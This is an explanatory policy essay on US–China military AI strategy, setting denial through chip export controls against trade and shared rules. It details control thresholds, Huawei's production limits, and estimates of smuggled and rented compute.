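# Isolation and arms races versus shared rules and open trade as responses to military AI

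## The two strategies and the claims each depends on

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning, logistics or cyber operations. The United States and China lead in the underlying technology and both have nuclear weapons, so much of the debate concerns what they should do about each other. Some people want to keep China behind by restricting its access to chips, tools and AI models while democracies build a lead. Others expect the capability to spread whatever anyone does, and want to prevent war through trade, law and agreed limits. Each position depends on several causal claims, and people who accept one often take the rest for granted.

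### What armed forces do with AI

A camera drone can carry an image-recognition model that picks out vehicles or ships and passes the target to an operator or directly to the drone's guidance system. At headquarters, decision-support software merges reports from satellites, radars and intercepted messages into one picture, then suggests a plan or predicts the enemy's next move. In cyber operations, a model searches software for flaws, which its user can repair or exploit.

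The Chinese military is asking for all of these. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of the military's public procurement documents. They include requests for software to identify targets on land, at sea, in the air and in space; drone swarms that coordinate attacks; and tools to detect network intrusions and improve cyber operations. Many are for decision support, perhaps because Chinese strategists distrust their inexperienced officers. The sums are often small and the deadlines short, which Bresnick takes as a sign that the military wants to learn cheaply what works. The requests don't show which systems it has managed to field.

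Systems like these spread more easily than missiles or bomb material. A missile has to be built in a factory, and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but a trained model is a file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that costs almost nothing to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one, because the material is so hard to make. Copying model weights requires no such material. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying for the expensive training.

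The technology is also dual-use. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that the Firefox browser's developers used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same capability to break in. Private companies build most of the technology for civilian customers. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), objects that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection to its military. Even if so, that may offer little reassurance, because an army can adopt a commercial model without its maker's help. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, appear repeatedly in the documents that Bresnick describes.

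An episode from June 2026 shows how difficult it is to restrict access to AI models. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released a model that any business could download, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). The US government later reversed the order.

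### Why the restrictions aim at chips

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips joined by fast connections. Running one copy takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen, but a military that wants thousands of copies processing sensor feeds at once also needs a great many chips. So compute affects both how good a country's models are and how much work they can do.

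Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient on four properties that matter to a regulator. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements.

| | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
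| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Each chip can be in only one data center at a time. Most importantly for controlling them, few companies can make the best chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment that year. Supply is harder to control for nuclear exporters, because each of the dual-use goods they try to restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. However, border guards can detect uranium by its radioactivity, which they can't do with chips.

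Control over chips gives more leverage over some military uses of AI than others. Bresnick notes that computer vision often needs no advanced chips, so chip restrictions would largely fail to limit drones that use it to recognize targets. Fusing sensor feeds and running large language models for commanders do require advanced chips, so restrictions could hold back headquarters far more than drones.

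### The denial strategy as a chain

The denial strategy is the attempt to keep a rival behind by restricting the inputs it needs. Its main instrument is the export control, a legal rule that forbids or licenses the sale of a good, service or technology to certain countries or users. US rules cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an extension in November 2026 to data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The reasoning runs:

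restricted inputs → less compute → weaker models → weaker forces → a safer world

Restricting inputs leaves China with less compute only if it cannot make, smuggle or rent enough to fill the gap.

The claim that less compute leads to weaker models is more contested. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and cites DeepSeek, which economized on memory and used synthetic data. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese labs, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. When both sides learn the same efficiency method, the side with more chips still comes out ahead. China gains ground through methods it keeps to itself, methods that help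 most when chips are short, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The isolation strategy also depends on weaker models leading to weaker forces. Anthropic expects a government to put a new capability into the field "in weeks, not years," and hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The military value of that lead depends on fast deployment. If an army takes three years to turn a model into a working weapon or staff system, a rival whose models are two years behind may match or surpass it on the battlefield.

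The last step is a political prediction, which counting chips cannot establish. Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression, give democracies time to set rules, ease the pressure on companies to skip safety work, and bring a stronger bargaining position with Beijing. Triolo fears that such a lead could instead provoke aggression. If the Chinese government were convinced that American companies were nearing a decisive breakthrough using Taiwanese chips, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. That would be a step toward preventive war, a war begun by a state that expects to be weaker later.

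Someone who is 80 percent confident in each of the four steps, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 percent confident in the whole chain. This calculation is crude, because most of the steps can succeed in part, but it shows why evidence that controls reduce China's chip supply cannot settle whether they improve safety.

### The framework strategy as a chain

The framework strategy is the attempt to prevent war through trade, law and agreed limits that also bind one's own side. Its chain is shorter:

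trade and rules → gains from peace and limits on dangerous uses → less reason to fight, even between equals

The case for open trade depends on an old theory that countries which profit from each other have more to lose by fighting. Shared rules would prohibit the most dangerous uses by agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) backed official US talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control. Denial fails if China catches up, whereas shared rules and open trade are supposed to keep working.

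Shared rules and open trade work only if both sides would rather keep a bargain than break it. Babic and Wong (2026) compare the situation to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who believes the other will cooperate with probability *p* expects 3*p* from the stag and 1 from the rabbit, so the stag is the better choice whenever *p* is above one third. In Babic and Wong's comparison, the stag partly represents avoiding shared disasters, such as a spiral of escalation that starts when one side overestimates the other.

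If deserting a partner who keeps faith is worth 4, deserting is the better choice whatever the partner does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) sees AI arms control in roughly this way. It argues that Beijing favors arms control because Beijing intends to cheat, while the rule of law would hold the United States to its word. The disagreement is therefore about how much a cheat would gain, and for how long. Verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others comply, matters because it reduces that gain. Washington and Moscow cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, but neither side had anything to gain by cheating, so a ban on a useful weapon would be a harder test of cooperation.

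### Three meanings of "stop"

Both sides of the chip debate promise to stop China. The Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* (2025) calls for restrictions, while DC Journal's *Want to Stop China* calls for selling chips to China so that it comes to depend on them. The word "stop" covers three different goals in this debate.

Prevention means the rival never gets the capability, and history gives little reason to expect that. CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

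Most careful supporters of controls claim only that they delay a rival's access to a capability. Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time," and Sastry and colleagues suggest that restrictions on compute may determine when a capability becomes available rather than whether it does. The value of a delay depends on how the leading side uses the extra time.

Limiting means that the rival has the capability but can use less of it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China makes, and even at 17 to 1 China would have a large AI industry.

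The same chip gap affects delay and limitation very differently. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's compute grows fourfold a year and that nothing else affects how good its models are. A country with a quarter of its rival's compute is then one year behind. With an eighth it is 18 months behind, and with a sixteenth, two years. Each doubling of the gap adds only six months. But the number of copies of a model a country can run falls in proportion to its chips, so a country with an eighth of the chips can run an eighth as many copies of the same model. A denial strategy might therefore not keep a capability from China for long, but it could still matter a good deal in a war that used large amounts of computing power.

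The distinction also affects how to weigh the evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser observe that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. This is strong evidence against prevention. It is weaker evidence against delay, because nobody knows how wide the gap would have been without the controls, and it is almost no evidence against limitation.

### Isolation, racing and the question of who is inside

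Denial is narrower than isolation, which cuts trade in general. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) stresses that US rules restrict training-class chips and the fast links between them, while American AI is still sold around the world. Governments also bargain with the restrictions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* recounts a 2025 deal in which Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and China eased its limits on rare earth exports. Denial can still move toward isolation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that control regimes grow over time, and each addition cuts off a little more trade.

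In an arms race, which is distinct from isolation, each side builds because the other does. This can feed a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another less safe and provoke a response. A government can race without withholding technology from its rival, by building as fast as it can while selling the rival chips. It can also withhold technology to avoid a race. Rhodium Group describes supporters of tight controls who argue that the United States can safely slow its own most dangerous AI work only if China slows down too.

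Analysts disagree about whether China is racing, and Beijing's decision on Nvidia's H200 chip is consistent with either view. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the common claim that China would press on if America slowed. He and Rosenwasser point out that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying the H200, even though it outperforms the Chinese alternatives. Bresnick interprets the same conduct as hedging, because Chinese officials were also considering H200 purchases for advanced research.

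Rules among democracies alone can restrain their members' own weapons and close gaps in their export controls, but they give China no new reason for restraint. A framework can give China that reason only if China is a member, which means the other members must deal with a government that many of them distrust.

### The main camps

Anthropic, Bresnick and other supporters of tight controls want stricter rules and better enforcement. Their opponents in the chip trade, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, want to keep China dependent on American hardware. The Trump administration treats AI as a race to win and reflects this in the subtitle of its AI Action Plan, as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes. Arms-control skeptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy expect China to break any agreement. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open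 to the world, regulate them at home and cooperate with rivals where the stakes are shared. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing and warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with a rival ahead, with a war, or with AI that nobody controls.

Many people combine elements of both strategies. Chatham House proposes layered controls on training, model use and cloud access, under rules that allies share. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* would restrict access where the military use is clear or a hostile government is involved, and is wary of going much further. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they will go best if the United States is well ahead.

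## How chip controls work and how much China can make itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls on chips. It began in late August 2022 with notices limiting sales to China by the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Its first full rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on October 7 and covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain machines for making chips. It also restricts a wider range of goods when the buyer wants them for a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip plant. A foreign company that uses American technology to make a listed chip needs a license to send it to China, so the rule applies to TSMC and practically every other advanced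 chipmaker. Americans need a license to help Chinese plants make advanced chips, wherever the equipment comes from.

Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Officials presenting the new rule instead wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) traces the phrase to a September speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser.

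### Scoring a chip

To separate restricted chips from ordinary ones, the rules give each chip a score, its total processing performance:

total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Most AI chips can run faster by using fewer bits, which makes the results less precise. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference in speed, so the H100 scores about 15,800 either way. If a chip's modes give different scores, the highest one counts. The formula in the legal text doubles the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, which gives the same figure as the operations per second on a data sheet.

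The main threshold is 4,800. It lies just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when officials drafted the 2022 rule.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | Score | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 0.49 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 16 | 12,032 | 2.5 |
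| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.7 |

The 2022 version of the rule had a loophole because it covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the computing performance of its A100 and H100, slowed their links to 400 gigabytes a second, and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 had the same score as the H100, 15,800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

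The October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed the loophole by dropping the test of link speed, as the National Law Review explains, so a high score was now enough to restrict a chip. According to Baker McKenzie, the revision also aimed to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones and wiring them together. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. An H100 covers 814 square millimeters and has a density of about 19. A quarter of an H100 would score only about 3,960, below the main threshold, but would have the same density. The revised rule would still restrict it, because the rule applies to any data center chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

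Nvidia responded with the H20, which it evidently designed to stay under the 2023 rule's limits. A lower tier of the rule begins at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scores 2,368. That tier also covers chips scoring above 1,600 if their density reaches 3.2, but the H20, a large chip with much of its arithmetic circuitry disabled, has a density of 2.9. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimate that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them weakened models like the H20, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. If all million had been H20s, their combined arithmetic throughput would have equaled that of about 150,000 H100s.

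The score leaves out memory, so the H20 was more useful than its 15 percent of an H100 suggests. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. The H20 reads about 4 trillion bytes a second. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, that limits a single user to 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The limit for an H100, which has slightly slower memory, is about 47. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip trains a model or serves many users at once, and the H20 is much slower than the H100 at both. The US government added a separate license requirement for the H20 in April 2025, which began a long argument over which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

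A threshold fixed at 4,800 also becomes stricter over time. A chip just under it can do about 30 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, but only about 9 percent as much as Nvidia's newer B300.

### Machines, memory and a rule for the whole world

A second layer of controls restricts what China would need to make good chips itself. The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The best ones from the Dutch company ASML use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019 under American pressure. The October 2022 rule restricted American tools for other steps, such as etching and depositing thin layers. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own limits in 2023, which was essential because their companies make many of the machines that American companies don't.

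In December 2024 the US government restricted more tools and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another, placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the supply. Chinese buyers had expected the restriction, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that they had accumulated about 13 million stacks by the time it took effect. Epoch AI also reports that in 2024 Huawei used an intermediary to buy roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. TSMC maintains that it complied with the rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told chip manufacturers to presume that any advanced chip with 30 billion or more transistors was restricted, unless an approved company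 vouched for it.

That same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups by their access to AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Most countries fell in between, each with a default cap of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 points each. Companies could qualify for larger amounts by accepting security conditions. The rule would have made it harder to route chips to China through third countries, but it would also have rationed chips to countries like India and Switzerland. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would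 rescind it.

### What limits Huawei

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make the processors. SMIC has only older lithography machines, which use a longer wavelength of light and cannot print the finest features in one pass. It instead prints a layer in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million.

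Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect that ruins it. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of these work, then at the same defect density only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips would work (0.7 to the power of 800/137 is 0.12). Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each. On the same assumption, 18 percent of such pieces would work. In the Ascend 950, the 2026 model, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimeters, which would raise the figure to 35 percent. The 950 is easier to make, but it does 8-bit arithmetic only about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

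For the moment, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. China's main memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2026. Epoch AI matched each version of the Ascend chip with the memory available for it to estimate Huawei's output for the year:

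| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half the chips use the slower memory and read 1.6 trillion bytes a second, 40 percent of the H20's rate. Huawei therefore intends them for processing prompts, which needs less memory traffic than generating answers.

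Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing capacity as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, with the capacity of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and could be as high as 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, although it assumes that Huawei makes more chips than Epoch AI expects.

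The two estimates are less independent than they look. Huawei publishes little about its production, and Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei's past sales from outside analysts. It estimates smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls that part speculative. Even if Huawei made twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, its output would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

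Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. It warns that Huawei's output could then stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That figure excludes chips with conventional memory, so it doesn't cover everything China could make without foreign parts. Huawei plans to drop those chips but could keep making them. In 2026, the 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese memory together come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

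Making more memory will not be enough for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's comparison for 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's factories can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total advantage of almost 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Huawei does somewhat better when measured by memory speed, with 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, but Nvidia should exceed that several times over by 2028. Huawei presented a faster schedule for its chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think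 the company is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Huawei's best way so far to compensate for its weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and systems of 8,192 are due at the end of 2026. This could partly make up for the weakness of each chip in some kinds of work, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much. Software is another handicap. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

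### Where the world's compute has gone

Chinese companies also own chips they bought abroad, so China has a larger share of the world's compute than Huawei's output suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including its own production. The estimate relies on customs records. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so trade data show where most of them go next. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 percent.

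China's share is 18 percent by number of chips but 10 percent by computing power, so its average chip is a little more than half as powerful as the world average. The difference between the two shares shows roughly how much computing power China loses by having weaker chips, and the controls account for much of it. They explain less of the gap between American and Chinese companies in the number of chips, because the American companies would probably have spent more anyway.

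Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its count is by owner rather than location, covers fewer Chinese chipmakers, and leaves out smuggled chips. By either count, the American lead is larger than the 6-to-1 lead Rhodium Group expects for 2027 without stricter enforcement.

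Epoch AI has also examined a single site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centers in China. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of the campus. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and together they could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The researchers found that three of the four were running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored ghost images around the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture.

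Satellite images can't show which chips are inside Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 3 to 12 percent across the interval. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

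The campus's weaker chips also use more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its current computing load at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 kilowatts for the 20,000-chip H100 cluster mentioned earlier. China has plenty of power, so it can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries.

### Whether controls build the rival they fear

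Critics object that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them, and that the controls give Huawei a protected home market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened. Sales figures fit this account. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years. Revenue from a captive market pays for research, and customers with no alternative find the faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Epoch AI takes that possibility seriously but thinks the process has barely begun.

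Supporters of controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and Blablová and Rahman point out that its 2017 AI plan already listed hardware as a weakness. This answers the claim that controls gave the Chinese government the idea, but it is less convincing about Chinese companies, which were less eager than the government to switch to domestic chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls because its chips were better and came with software that worked. The controls made Alibaba and ByteDance need a domestic supplier, which years of industrial policy had failed to do.

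But the critics overlook how good Chinese chip designers already were when they could use TSMC's factories. The controls took the best manufacturer away from a rival industry that already existed. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910A of 2019 had twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip that year, the V100. In 2022 the Chinese startup Biren designed the BR100, which was slightly faster on paper than Nvidia's H100, but it never went on general sale because export restrictions cut Biren off from TSMC.

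The ban on buying good Nvidia chips therefore helps Huawei by removing a competitor, while the limits on machines, memory and foreign factories hold down what it can make. So far the limits have had the stronger effect. Huawei has more customers than chips, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that it has put off selling abroad. Restricting only the chips and not the machines would come much closer to producing the result the critics fear.

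Two earlier embargoes had different results. CoCom, which lasted from 1950 to 1994, limited the processing speed of computers sold to the Soviet bloc, much as the present rules do, and raised the limits repeatedly as ordinary office machines became faster than they allowed. The Soviet Union built its own computer industry. In the late 1960s its planners set aside several Soviet designs to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The copies went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM already had newer machines on the market. The Soviet industry supplied its own bloc for two decades but did not become a serious competitor elsewhere.

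CoCom was only part of the reason Soviet technology lagged. Soviet factories also had little reason to please their customers, and central planning slowed many industries that no embargo touched. China has fiercely competing private companies, a huge consumer electronics business and engineers who until recently worked with the best factories in the world, so it ought to do better than the Soviet Union did under similar restrictions.

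The precedent that critics of chip controls most often cite is the American rules on satellite exports. After an inquiry into whether US companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of munitions, effective March 1999. A satellite with even a minor American part then fell under arms-export rules. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and from 2005 Chinese rockets launched several of them. American companies lost considerable world market share, though the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s makes it hard to say how much the rules contributed. Meanwhile, China built its own communications satellites and launched one for Nigeria in 2007. The United States relaxed the rules for most customers in 2014, but not for China.

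The satellite rules failed because Europe could supply the same technology and had not agreed to restrict its exports. Nearly all the most advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory come from four companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. The controls on these two inputs therefore resemble CoCom more than the satellite rules, and they depend on allies continuing to take part.

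The satellite problem has already returned elsewhere in the chip industry. Huawei's long-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack layers of processor circuits so that it can fit in more transistors without making them smaller. Stacking needs machines that bond the layers together, and the leading suppliers, Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria, can sell most of theirs to China freely. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. The controls on one of the etching steps cover the American company Lam Research but not its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, with transistors that SMIC lacks the machines to print.

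## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies use many more advanced chips than Huawei can make and Nvidia can legally sell them. Smugglers bring some into China through third countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies also rent time on chips in foreign data centers, which was largely legal until November 2026. In early 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to add up the computing power from every source. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

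| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggling and renting together supply slightly more than half of China's compute. They are also the two least certain entries.

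### Counting chips that nobody declares

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates the total twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from smuggled chips sold to buyers in China.

The supply-side count draws on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the total.

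The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Federal prosecutors charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which would be about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that was forwarding them to China. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the intermediary had nowhere to put most of what it bought.

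The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to 111,000 H100s, because most are newer and faster. The missing chips haven't necessarily gone to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

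Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It then subtracts roughly another 20 percent for errors in the reporting. At the midpoint of each range, the figure falls from 282,000 to about 153,000.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that ever becomes public. Nobody knows this share, and the answer depends on it more than on anything else:

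| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 percent | 612,000 |
| 50 percent | 306,000 |
| 80 percent | 191,000 |

This calculation is simplified. Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew random values for all the inputs and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate reproduces almost that entire range.

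Epoch AI's central guess for the detection rate is 25 percent, influenced by the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a 25 percent rate implies about 460,000 undetected H100-equivalents, more than three further schemes as large as the one alleged at Supermicro. It's hard to believe that so many schemes of that size stayed hidden, so either most of the undetected chips moved in smaller shipments or the detection rate is higher. But the Commerce Department held up shipments to Supermicro's intermediary long before the indictment became public, so other large investigations could be under way now.

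Sales inside China are easier to observe, because selling restricted chips is legal there and dealers advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, a method it took from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers selling 204 to 12,000 chips each, which gives a range from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. After adding chips that companies import without a dealer, Epoch AI reaches a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

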